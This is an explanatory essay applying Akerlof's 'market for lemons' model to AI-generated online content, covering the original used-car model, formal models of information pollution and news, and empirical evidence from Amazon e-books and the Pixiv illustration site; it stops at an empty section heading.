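# Akerlof's "market for lemons" applied to AI-generated online content

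## Akerlof's 1970 model and what it requires

The "market for lemons" is an economic model of trade in goods whose quality sellers can see but buyers cannot judge before they pay. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car, and economists use it for any low-quality item in such a market. The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the model to show that bad goods can drive good ones off a market until trade shrinks or stops. Since late 2022, commentators and economists have applied the same reasoning to online text, images and reviews, which AI systems now produce at very little cost. Their argument usually merges three claims: readers cannot see quality, supply has grown, and good producers leave. Akerlof's paper explains how hidden quality can make good producers leave even when supply has not grown.

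Akerlof wrote "The Market for 'Lemons'" in 1966–67, his first year as an assistant professor at Berkeley. In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), he recalls that he had set out to explain why sales of new cars swung so widely, since those swings were then a major factor in the business cycle. This led him to ask why people bought new cars instead of used ones, and much of the answer seemed to be that they distrusted the motives of anyone selling a used car. Horse traders had known for centuries that an owner's wish to sell is a reason to doubt the horse's quality. In his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2001), Akerlof described a seller putting a live eel down an old nag's throat to make her frisky. Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about an item's quality than the buyer does.

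Two journals rejected Akerlof's paper as trivial. A third sent referee reports arguing that it was wrong, because merchants sort and sell eggs by grade, and if Akerlof were right nobody could trade anything. The referees were right about the eggs, but this is consistent with the paper, since people grade eggs to deal with the problem it describes. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* finally published it, and in 2001 Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz.

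### The used-car example

Akerlof chose cars because they are concrete and easy to understand, and he did not claim the example was realistic. It has two groups, owners and buyers. The owners have N cars, whose quality, x, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. Every car ought to change hands, because buyers value it more than its owner does.

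If buyers cannot tell the cars apart, all the cars have the same price, p. An owner will sell only if his car is worth no more than p to him, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. A buyer who understands this values one of these cars at 1.5 × p/2, or 3p/4, which is less than p, so nobody buys.

At p = 1, owners of the better half of the cars keep them. The rest have an average quality of 0.5, and a buyer values such a car at 0.75, which is less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars between 0.75 and 1 withdraw as well. The average falls to 0.375, which a buyer values at about 0.56. Each price cut removes the best of the remaining cars, so buyers still value the average car at less than the new price. Raising the price does not help either, because at a price of 2 every car is on offer, but the average quality is 1 and buyers will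 pay no more than 1.5.

If buyers could see quality, a car of quality 1 would sell for between 1 and 1.5, and a car of quality 2 for between 2 and 3. The average gain would be half a unit per car, or N/2 for all N cars, provided the buyers had enough money. This gain disappears when quality is hidden, even though the cars and people's tastes are the same.

This is called adverse selection. Good items leave the market because buyers cannot see their quality and will pay only the price of an average item. The term comes from insurance, where Akerlof saw the same effect among Americans over 65. Raising premiums cannot fix the insurer's problem, because healthy people drop out and leave the applicants most certain to need the money. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey in which 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65.

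The market's complete collapse depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the worst car had a quality of 1 instead of 0, with everything else the same. At a price of 2, owners would offer all the cars, and the average quality would be 1.5. Buyers would value the average car at 2.25, so every car would sell. Hidden quality always puts pressure on sellers of good products to leave, but how many do depends on how bad the worst products are and how much more buyers value the products than sellers do.

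Real used-car markets have not collapsed. Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Durables and lemons*, use Danish registry data to estimate that hidden quality costs an owner 12 percent of the original purchase price when selling after one year and 6 percent after two. Fewer people sell, but the market survives, largely because households that lose income sell good cars anyway. Earlier tests disagree. A 1982 study of used pickup trucks found no support for the model, while Peterson and Schneider (2014), in *Adverse selection in the used-car market*, found adverse selection that they traced to engines and transmissions.

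### Bad money and honest business

Akerlof writes that bad cars drive out good ones in much the way that bad money drives out good, a principle called Gresham's law after a sixteenth-century adviser to the English crown. In both cases, this happens because the good and bad items exchange at the same rate. He notes that the comparison is only partial, since cars exchange at the same rate because the buyer cannot tell good from bad, while both sides can presumably tell good coins from bad ones.

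Selgin, in *Gresham's Law*, identifies legal compulsion as the force that holds the two coins at the same value. Where the law punishes people for refusing worn or debased coins at face value, everyone spends the bad coins and hoards or exports the good ones. Where no such law applies, good coins have sometimes prevailed. After the California gold rush, for example, private mints competed to make gold coins, and the reputable mints thrived while the others failed. The bad can therefore drive out the good through two different mechanisms, and only Akerlof's requires that someone be ignorant of quality.

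Akerlof also used the model to quantify the cost of dishonesty. He counted both what customers lose when they are cheated and the sales honest sellers lose because customers no longer believe them. In the used-car example, the lost sales are the whole cost. Nobody is cheated because nobody buys, but the market shrinks from N cars to none, and society loses half a unit per car. Sellers also have little incentive to improve their goods when buyers judge by the average, because a seller who does so raises the average for everyone but keeps very little of the benefit.

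### Counteracting institutions

People do buy used cars, so something must be limiting the problem. Akerlof calls the arrangements that reduce uncertainty about quality "counteracting institutions" and gives four examples.

- Guarantees move the risk of a bad purchase from the buyer to the seller.
- Brand names indicate quality and also give the customer a way to retaliate, by not buying again.
- Chains work like brands. American chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities because travellers do not know the local places, whereas residents can usually find something they like better.
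- Licences certify a level of skill in doctors, lawyers and barbers. Akerlof puts degrees in the same class, and to some degree even the Nobel Prize.

Used-car dealers fit the list too, since they can inspect cars and have reputations to lose. They charge more than private sellers for the same type of car. People who buy a lemon tend to resell it soon afterwards, and Biglaiser, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Intermediaries and Product Quality in Used Car Markets*, found that dealers' customers are less likely to do so. The researchers also found some evidence that dealers match good cars with customers who care more about quality, which could explain part of the pattern, but they judged that hidden quality explains more.

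Akerlof warns that because these institutions are by nature large or collective, harmful "concentrations of power" can develop around them. In India, for example, people starting a business would go to an established "managing agency" because its reputation reassured investors. A reputation for honest dealing earns a monopoly profit when few firms have one. According to one survey he cites, managing agencies controlled 65.7 percent of the net worth of India's public limited companies.

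A good seller can also try to prove quality directly with a signal, an observable act or mark that shows quality because it costs a good producer less than a bad one. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where the producers are job applicants and the signal is education. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying leaves a more productive worker with 1.25 and a less productive worker with 0.5, while either would get 1 without studying. Only the more productive workers study, so the employers' guess is correct, even though the education has taught nobody anything. If studying cost both groups the same, both would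 make the same choice and the diploma would carry no information.

### From cars to articles

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Akerlof's prize, reduces the model to two qualities, high and low. Sellers of high-quality items leave the market when those items are worth more to them than the average item is worth to buyers. This version is easy to apply to writing.

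In an invented example, a sound article costs 6 to produce and is worth 10 to a reader, while a poor imitation costs 0.1 and is worth 1. If a share q of all articles is sound and the reader cannot tell which, the most the reader will pay for any article is 10q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 9q. Sound producers cover their costs only if 1 + 9q is at least 6, so q must be at least 5/9, or about 56 percent.

| Sound articles | Worthless articles | Most a reader will pay | Margin on a sound article | Margin on a worthless one |
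|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 7.75 | 1.75 | 7.65 |
| 75 | 60 | 6.00 | 0 | 5.90 |
| 75 | 400 | 2.42 | −3.58 | 2.32 |
| 0 | 400 | 1.00 | none on sale | 0.90 |

With 75 sound articles and 25 worthless ones, the market works imperfectly. Imitators make more than four times as much profit per article as sound producers, which attracts more imitators. The sixty-first worthless article pushes the price below 6, the cost of producing a sound one. With 400 worthless articles, the reader will pay about 2.42, and the sound producers leave. Worthless articles still trade, because they cost less to produce than they are worth to the reader, but the gain of 4 on each sound article, 300 in total, is lost.

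In this example, the large number of imitations hurts good producers only because readers cannot tell which articles are sound. If they could, they would still pay up to 10 for each sound article, whether there were 25 worthless ones or 400. A growing supply can also hurt good producers through dilution, which spreads the same readers over more items whether or not quality is hidden.

The example also leaves out the fact that a publisher can sell the same article thousands of times, whereas a car goes to one buyer. The 6 is best read as the cost per expected reader, so a writer with a large and loyal audience can stay in business at a price too low for a beginner.

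### What has to be true

Akerlof's argument holds online only if readers cannot judge quality before they pay. That is plausible for a market report behind a paywall and less so for a novel with a free first chapter. Some defects, such as an invented statistic, can stay hidden even after reading. These are the worst case, because readers who do not discover a defect will not avoid the brand because of it.

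Sellers must also know something that readers do not. AI output doesn't fit this condition neatly, because a publisher who posts machine-written text without checking it may not know whether a given article is sound. *Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (2023), which applies the lemons model to published studies, allows for sellers who are unaware of a defect as well as those who conceal it. Akerlof notes that trade continues if buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality. Owners who knew nothing about their own cars would value each at the average of 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and all the cars would sell. This result is less reassuring for online content, because a publisher who has not checked an article knows that it is unchecked, while the reader does not. In addition, the sound producers in the invented example need to know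 only their own costs in order to leave.

Akerlof's model requires that sound and worthless work sell at the same price and that buyers have no working signal to tell them apart. Clean prose and a tidy list of references may once have signaled quality because they took effort. If software lets everyone produce them with almost no effort, they fail Spence's test. The discussion of remedies covers whether signed data about a file's origin, or a hidden pattern in AI output, can pass it.

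Price is hard to define when pages are free to readers and the money comes from advertisers. A reader who expects a bad page cannot offer less for it and can only click less often or go elsewhere, so any lemons effect would have to show up in traffic first. If advertisers pay the same rate per view for good and bad pages, the good ones can lose out even when readers can easily tell the difference. That would be closer to Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good even when people can tell them apart, than to Akerlof's model, in which buyers cannot judge quality before they buy.

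Finally, good producers must be able and willing to leave the market. The owner of a good car can keep it instead of selling. A writer can take other work, but many people write for reputation, a cause or pleasure, and may continue even if they are paid nothing. They resemble the Danish households that sold good cars for reasons unrelated to the price.

None of these conditions involves AI, and a machine can write both the sound and the worthless articles in the example. Suppose AI tools cut the cost of producing and checking a sound article from 6 to 2. Producers who use them can then cover their costs if only one article in nine is sound. With 75 sound articles among 400 worthless ones, they would still receive about 2.42 per article and stay in business, while writers whose costs remained at 6 would have left the market.

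## How the argument was applied to AI-generated content

### Strangers, paintings and sleep masks

In December 2022, within a month of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, Lars Doucet (2022) argued in *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off* that chatbots would make strangers on the internet as hard to trust as used-car sellers. Doucet, whose background is in video games, posted the essay on his own site, Fortress of Doors. He disclosed that his employer's lead investor was a fund led by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

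In Doucet's version of the argument, the seller is someone making a phone call, and the buyer is the person who spends time answering it. In the early 1990s he would never have thought to ignore a call, because nine in ten came from someone his family knew. Now few people answer unknown numbers, so calls from honest strangers go unanswered along with the spam. He expected the same to happen online. Spammers used to have to choose between quantity and quality, because a message copied a million times is easy to spot, but a chatbot can write a million different messages and respond to the replies. One person could run a thousand accounts that chat about knitting or trout fishing and later all take the same side in a political argument.

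In Doucet's version of the argument, fake people are the lemons and genuine strangers are the good cars. The genuine strangers leave because they cannot prove that they are genuine. Doucet predicted that people would move from large open networks to private groups whose members already know each other, and to platforms that verify their users are human. Some would go offline altogether. He made seven predictions, including rising property prices, and opened a betting market on how many would hold up by the end of 2027, with himself as the judge.

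He also listed ways he could be wrong. The technology might not get cheaper. By his account, a chat then cost a few cents, and even one cent per email would discourage a spammer from sending a million. People might need human contact less than he supposed, AI might turn out to be a perfect substitute for it, or he might have missed something else. The doubt about human contact matters most for the lemons argument, because a bot is a lemon only to someone who would rather have talked to a person.

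*AI-generated lemons* (Howell and Potgieter, 2023), presented at a conference in Madrid in June 2023, applied the argument to scientific journals and social media platforms. Howell and Potgieter worried that very cheap text would crowd out better discourse, and they cited research in which people were largely unable to tell AI text from human text. The difficulty of telling the texts apart could create a lemons problem, whereas the crowding out is a separate problem, dilution. They proposed a credible signal that the author is authentic, but this would not help with dilution, because an editor who knows that a thousand submissions come from real scientists still has to read them all.

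In *When Art Becomes a Lemon*, the legal scholar Jérôme De Cooman (2023) defined a lemon differently, as a work in the art market that is not genuine, however good it looks. His blog post *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* gives the example of the *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by one of Leonardo's students and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo. If buyers value human work more than AI work but cannot tell the two apart, human artists will lose in the same way as Akerlof's owners of good cars.

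De Cooman gives three reasons to expect AI art to be worth less. Viewers rate a picture lower when they know a machine made it, auction prices fell back after one early sensation, and AI works may not qualify for copyright. His evidence that buyers cannot tell AI art from human art is weaker, because it relies on how one type of image generator learns. The generator competes with a second program until that program can do no better than chance at telling generated images from real ones, which is little evidence of what an experienced collector can see. He also concedes that labelling a work's origin does nothing for buyers who care only about how it looks. Many readers of a market report are in a similar position, since they want accurate information and care who wrote the report mainly as a clue to its accuracy.

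The best-known recent version of the argument, *Selling Lemons* by the designer Frank Chimero (2025), gives AI-generated content only one short paragraph and leaves readers to work out how the argument applies. His main example is sleep masks. Brands called MZOO, YFONG and WAOAW use their higher margins to buy sponsored places in search results. He sees the same decline in dating apps, search engines, social media and hiring. In his account, the cause is platform incentives. Platforms sell visibility, so sellers do better by gaming the ranking than by improving the product, and the result can get worse even when everyone behaves reasonably.

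Chimero's point about margins fits Akerlof's model well, because a seller whose goods cost almost nothing to make can outbid an honest one for attention. Some of his other examples involve no hidden quality, such as low-effort podcast clips, which anyone scrolling past can recognize as low-effort. They fill the feed because, as he puts it, good ideas don't come often enough to keep up with the algorithm. AI would make such filler cheaper to produce, but the platforms were already rewarding it.

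### A model in which cheaper AI does harm

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, turned the analogy into a formal model. They cite industry reports that the price of using AI models fell by more than 90 percent in two years, which also settles Doucet's doubt about cost. They use the model to study how such a fall affects the mix of good and bad content.

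Producers combine AI with skilled labour, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can swap one for the other. When it is above 1, cheaper AI replaces so much labour that AI's share of total costs rises. When it is below 1, producers still need the labour, and AI's share falls. Zhang and Zhang assume that it is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content. Under this assumption, AI can produce a fluent but worthless article by itself but can only assist with a sound one.

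Cheaper AI therefore reduces the cost of low-quality content by a larger percentage than that of high-quality content. In the paper's simulation, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is 1.5 for low-quality content and 0.75 for high-quality content, a unit of AI costs 1 and a unit of labour costs 8. If AI and labour also carry equal weight in producing both kinds of content, halving the price of AI cuts the cost of a low-quality item by 41 percent and that of a high-quality item by 22 percent.

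The rest of the model is a game in three stages. A platform decides how strictly to moderate and how much to promote each kind of content. Producers then decide how much of each to make. Finally, consumers see an unreliable sign of an item's quality and decide whether to pay the cost of checking it. Zhang and Zhang identify a market failure at each stage:

- Producers of bad content do not pay for the harm it does to readers and to public trust.
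- The platform earns advertising revenue from whatever it promotes, so it may moderate too little and promote too much bad content.
- Consumers check too little, because checking makes the signs of quality more reliable for everyone, while only the person who checks bears the cost.

When AI gets cheaper, bad content increases, takes a larger share of attention and lowers total welfare. Zhang and Zhang call this the "Paradox of AI Progress". The mechanism differs from Akerlof's because a producer's income per item depends on how much the platform promotes it, not on readers' beliefs about average quality. Producers of good content lose out because bad content is cheaper to make and competes for the same attention.

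Zhang and Zhang ran the simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. Low-quality content received 95 percent of attention when AI cost 0.6 and 57 percent when it cost 1.4. The price of AI was much more weakly linked to welfare, with a correlation of only 0.167. The simulation cannot test the assumption about labour because it is built on that assumption. Zhang and Zhang also acknowledge that they did not estimate their parameters from data.

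That assumption now looks less safe. AI systems do a good deal of skilled work, such as programming, with little human help. If AI can replace labour in good content as easily as in bad, both costs fall together and the paradox no longer arises. This is most plausible where a producer can easily test the output, as with code, or where the facts are already published. It is less plausible for a news report that depends on someone sitting through a trial or persuading a witness to talk.

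The model also keeps the cost of checking fixed as AI gets cheaper, even though readers can use AI to check content too. When Zhang and Zhang lowered that cost in the simulation, low-quality content's share of attention fell from 77 to 61 percent and welfare rose slightly, but trust, oddly, fell.

### When publishing lies pays

The second model, from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), centers on the need for someone to go and find things out. It treats news as something that advertisers fund and readers get free. Informed readers, a share ω of the total, can tell truth from lies instantly and at no cost, while the rest cannot tell at all. Producers can publish truthful stories, untruthful ones or both, and an untruthful story costs a fraction θ of what a truthful one costs.

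Suppose every producer starts out truthful and 60 percent of readers are informed. A truthful story attracts both groups, while a lie attracts only the uninformed 40 percent. Publishing a lie is therefore profitable if it costs less than 40 percent as much as publishing the truth. If both groups value news equally, all producers stay truthful as long as the informed share of readers plus the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of the truth is greater than 1 (ω + θ > 1).

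Below that point, the market contains both truth and lies. Lies do not take over completely, because informed readers concentrate on the remaining truthful stories and make them profitable again. Still, if 60 percent of readers are informed and their appetite for news has the value Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their charts, lies make up 59 percent of new stories when a lie costs 30 percent as much as the truth, and 86 percent when it costs 20 percent as much.

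Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly confident that AI makes lies relatively cheaper to produce. They are less sure how it affects the share of informed readers, since it helps people both make fakes and detect them, but they presume that the fakers gain more. AI also spreads existing information more efficiently. People may then produce less new information, because a scoop is worth less if everyone has it at once, or more, because research becomes cheaper.

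The fourth effect is lost visits. When an AI system answers a reader's question from a newspaper's reporting, the newspaper gets no visit and no advertising revenue. This does damage even if every story is true and every reader knows it. News goes out of date, so producers must keep replacing it. Gathering news is harder when there is little existing information to build on, so if the stock of information falls too low, it shrinks to nothing. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrative curve, the stock settles at about 6.2 units when intermediaries take 20 percent of readers' time and about 5.0 when they take 40 percent. Above roughly 50 percent, it collapses whatever its starting level.

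In this case, good producers leave even though quality is not hidden, and more reliable AI makes the problem worse. Readers who know that a chatbot makes mistakes have a reason to visit the original source, but they lose that reason as the chatbot improves. A lemons problem, by contrast, would normally ease as the product became more reliable.

Wei Li (2025), in a published *Discussion* of the paper, praised the framework but asked when the harm outweighs the benefit. AI answers take visits from publishers but can also bring new readers to the news, and the paper gives no threshold at which one effect exceeds the other. Without rough estimates of the main quantities, Li wrote, readers cannot tell how large the effects are or which matter most. For instance, the numbers behind the collapse at 50 percent were chosen to illustrate a curve rather than estimated from data.

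Li also objected that stories in the model are either true or false, and that the share of informed readers is fixed. Real content varies in quality, and people can become informed by spending time or money on checking. She also distinguished news from science. News depends on attention, while grants, licences and subscriptions pay for much of the work in science, so losing visits would hurt a newspaper much more than a laboratory.

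Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model also leaves out reputation. In it, a producer who lies today earns just as much tomorrow, so brand names can't limit the problem as Akerlof thought they would. They acknowledge this omission and cite field evidence that concern about AI fakes increases demand for the most trusted news sources.

### From market failure to epistemic erosion

Unlike a bad used car, which hurts the person who buys it, bad information can also hurt people who never read it. This is how a market failure could become epistemic erosion, a decline in a society's ability to establish and share what is true. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, describe one source of the damage, pseudo-scientific articles that imitate research. They argue that AI makes these imitations cheaper and harder to detect, and their example is an article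 with the chatbot Grok 3 as a co-author.

Both formal models treat checking as a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without paying for it. If checking a statistic costs $5 and the answer is worth $1 to each of 20 readers, the check is worth $20 in total, but no single reader will spend $5 to gain $1. Fakes that are cheap to make increase the number of claims that need checking without giving anyone a better reason to check them.

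A reader fooled by one website becomes warier of others, so much of the damage falls on honest publishers. Zhang and Zhang treat this shared trust as a stock that bad content depletes, and they suggest that persistent pollution by such content can trap a society at a low level of trust. Their equation for trust does not produce a trap by itself, because trust settles at one level for a given amount of pollution and recovers if the pollution falls. A trap requires low trust to cause more pollution, for example because disillusioned readers stop paying for sound work.

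Distrust can also help people with something to hide. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone confronted with real evidence can claim that it is fake, an advantage the legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend." *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. This claim can help him procedurally even if the judges do not believe it.

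In this version of the lemons problem, genuine recordings lose value because people cannot tell them from fakes, and liars want that confusion to last so they can dismiss real recordings as fake. The tactic works only if the audience is unsure, however, and a recent case from Sudan suggests that it often is not. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people responded when a public figure claimed on Twitter that a damaging recording was AI-generated. Most rejected the claim, pointing to insider jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not yet imitate.

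One case cannot show how often such denials succeed, and the reasons people gave may not last. As voice cloning improves, jokes and jargon will be weaker evidence that a recording is real. Some people also had reasons unrelated to technology, including one who told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

### The case for better-informed buyers

Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* that buyers have more to gain from AI than sellers, whereas the arguments above give sellers most of the benefit. Firms have long exploited customers' limited time and attention. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, in which at most 0.2 percent of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second. An AI assistant can read the whole agreement, compare it with others and help the customer complain. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison,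 quoted by Cowen (2026) in *The economics of agents*, expects personal AI agents to make people somewhat more rational in their dealings with companies, though he is unsure who will gain overall.

In the terms of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, Page expects AI to raise the share of informed readers. The market stays truthful only if that share and the relative cost of a lie add up to more than 100 percent (ω + θ > 1). If AI cuts the relative cost of a lie from 50 to 20 percent, more than 80 percent of readers must be informed, rather than more than 50 percent.

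Early evidence on AI shoppers is mixed. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University gave eight language models simulated shopping tasks. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that even an assistant that ranks products correctly can leave some shoppers worse off. The shortlist changes which differences stand out, so a shopper may switch to a cheaper product whose lower quality outweighs the saving.

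Page's argument is strongest where the facts are in a document that nobody has time to read. An invented statistic is harder to detect, because the assistant has to check sources outside the article, and the true figure may not exist anywhere. The publisher also loses a visit when an assistant reads the news for someone, so the assistant can solve the problem of hidden quality for its user while making it harder to fund the reporting it relies on.

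Readers can also adapt without AI. *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (Kranton and McAdams, 2024) models people who share stories with their followers. Suppliers earn more when more people see their stories, and each supplier decides whether to pay for proper research. Readers cannot observe a story's quality directly, but each gets a clue about it that is right more often than not, and they share the story if they think it is probably good.

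When most stories are good, people share carelessly and ignore faint signs that something is wrong. A little misinformation makes people pickier about what they share. Bad stories then lose more of their audience than good ones do, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to do the research. Suppose 70 of 100 suppliers were producing good stories. After 10 producers of misinformation arrive, the number of suppliers producing good stories might rise to 73. The share of good stories still falls, from 70 percent to 66, but readers have more of them. Kranton and McAdams show that the number of good stories rises whenever most stories would have been good without the misinformation.

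The benefit does not last if misinformation keeps growing. Once bad stories outnumber good ones by enough, people share so little that suppliers no longer gain from doing research, and eventually the only good stories come from suppliers who would have produced them anyway. The benefit also depends on readers having clues about which stories are good. If AI fakes became so convincing that these clues were no better than a coin toss, good and bad stories would spread equally well, and readers' pickiness would not reward research.

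## What happened to sales and readers' trust when AI-generated work arrived

Adverse selection should lower prices for all work, reduce good producers' earnings, drive some of them out of the market and lower average quality. Dilution also reduces good producers' earnings, so a fall in their income does not show which of the two is responsible. Comparing how well bad and good items sell helps to distinguish them.

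In a hypothetical genre, readers buy 10,000 novels a month, 100 copies of each of 100 titles. Then another 100 novels are published, all machine-written and weaker. If readers can tell the difference, they might still buy 20 copies of each new novel because it is cheap, which leaves 80 for each of the originals. This is dilution, and no reader is deceived. It becomes a lemons problem if readers can't tell the difference. All 200 novels then sell equally well, at no more than 50 copies each, and total sales probably fall because the average novel is now worse.

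### Self-published novels on Amazon

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in 14,419 romances, thrillers, fantasy novels and other genre fiction. Nearly all were self-published, and all were released as e-books on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the big publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and sorted the books by the share of text it attributed to AI. Buyers were not told whether any of the books contained AI-generated text.

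| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Counting pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales, books without detected AI text sold on average about 1.9 times as many copies as books with more than 25 percent AI text. Books that were more than half AI text sold even worse, making up 15 percent of titles but 7.9 percent of those sales.

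So readers distinguish between novels when they buy. They could do this without spotting AI, since a familiar name, a sample chapter, other people's ratings or Amazon's rankings could all steer them towards better books. Whatever clues they use work at least partly, whereas Akerlof's model assumes that buyers have none.

Although sales per AI book were weak, AI books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. (The 12.1 percent in the table is lower because it pools launches from the whole period.) A few sold very well, and the top earner made $643,000 from 80,431 copies.

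Meanwhile, the average launch revenue of books without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Low-earning AI books did not pull these averages down, because the calculation excludes them. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the pattern dilution, a term also used in copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on books, Judge Chhabria suggested that a flood of competing works could determine whether such training is lawful, but he found no evidence of such a flood in that case.

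The stock of released books in the paper's sample grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample contains nothing older than January 2023, so steady releases alone would have produced 13-fold growth over those 13 quarters. The remaining factor of about three reflects faster releases. The gap between growth in titles and revenue is also partly due to the books' age, because novels tend to earn most around their launch, and every book in the sample was new in early 2023 while many were old by 2026. Comparing launch revenue avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of dilution.

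It is harder to establish whether AI caused the fall. Books without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 sales ranks in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, compared with 63 percent where AI books were most common. Some of that difference would appear even if readers picked books at random, because AI books made up more of the catalogue. Revenue per book without AI text rose in only one genre, fantasy and horror, where AI books arrived latest and were least common. It rose there by 35 percent, which counts against a market-wide slump as the cause, but that one genre may have had a boom of its own. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations.

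The detector is another weak point. Its maker reports error rates well below 1 percent, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites tests of leading detectors on literary prose. The detectors caught 97 percent of what a model wrote from a simple prompt, but only 3 percent of what it wrote after extra training on one author's books. Some of the books in the table's first row may therefore be AI-written, probably by people more skilled at using AI.

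### What readers gained

Lower earnings for authors do not necessarily harm readers. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases of Amazon e-books of all kinds rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Releases of travel books grew ninefold. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon said its internal figures did not show growth on that scale but declined to share them.

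Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books. They found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, in 30 percent during 2023 and in more than 60 percent by late 2025. That is about the share we would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022.

AI books averaged 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for other books. Much of that gap exists because AI books are newer and cluster in different categories. Reimers and Waldfogel, who use the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales, estimate that an AI book attracts 61 percent fewer ratings after adjusting for both differences. AI books also have lower average scores, at 4.22 stars against 4.46. Their average price is $7.93 against $16.53, whereas in a pure lemons market both kinds of book would sell at the same price.

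Readers may be responding partly to the author's name. Authors who had published before 2023 used AI in about 10 percent of their later books, while authors who first appeared after 2022 used it in more than 40 percent. Those who took up AI also tended to have earlier books that sold poorly. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap between those written with and without AI shrank to 35 to 40 percent of its original size, so most of the difference comes from which authors use AI.

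They then estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from books beyond what they pay. AI books raised it by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. These gains are small given that releases tripled, and in a revised version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) call them modest. The added books improved the choice among less popular titles, which helps a reader who wants any decent guide to a small town in Portugal, but they did not improve the 200 most popular new books in each category each month.

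The estimate defines quality as whatever makes people buy a book, so it counts a reader tricked into buying a bad one as having gained. This flaw matters for the lemons argument. The star ratings reduce the concern somewhat, because a score of 4.22 out of 5 suggests that most raters didn't regret buying. But a typical AI book has very few raters, and readers may not notice some defects in a health guide or a history.

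### Did human creators leave?

Falling revenue gives authors a reason to stop writing, but researchers cannot tell who stopped from a sample of books on sale, because authors who quit add no new books to it. To measure exit, researchers have to follow the same authors over time.

Reimers and Waldfogel tracked the output of authors who published their first book between 2010 and 2022, in eight narrow categories such as sports biography and alternative history, adjusting for how output normally changes over a career. Output held steady until the middle of 2023 and then rose above its earlier level. Some of the increase came from authors who had started using AI, but the revised paper reports that their output without AI stayed stable too. The totals for all authors also suggest that output without AI has not fallen. If 60 percent of 300,000 monthly releases contain AI, about 120,000 do not,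 which is slightly more than the whole market produced per month in 2022.

The last step of adverse selection, in which good producers leave the market, had not shown up in books by the end of 2025. It could still happen, because novels take a long time to write and AI's share of fiction sales kept rising into 2026.

Illustrators quickly began posting less work when AI-generated images arrived. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, around the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. A month later, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of comics, because the tool was poor at keeping a character looking the same from one panel to the next. Comic artists were therefore a natural comparison group. Relative to them, illustrators who did not use AI uploaded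 10.1 percent less work after the launch. The fall was 14.3 percent among creators who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial pages.

Pixiv labels AI posts, relying on uploaders' declarations and its own detection. Viewers could therefore usually tell which pictures were AI-generated, and anyone can judge an illustration by looking at it. Even so, human illustrators received fewer bookmarks per post, and they cut back most on franchises, such as Pokémon, where AI pictures were most numerous. Because so little was hidden from viewers, this is the clearest case of dilution causing good producers to withdraw, an effect people usually attribute to a lemons problem.

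### Stock analysis before and after a ban

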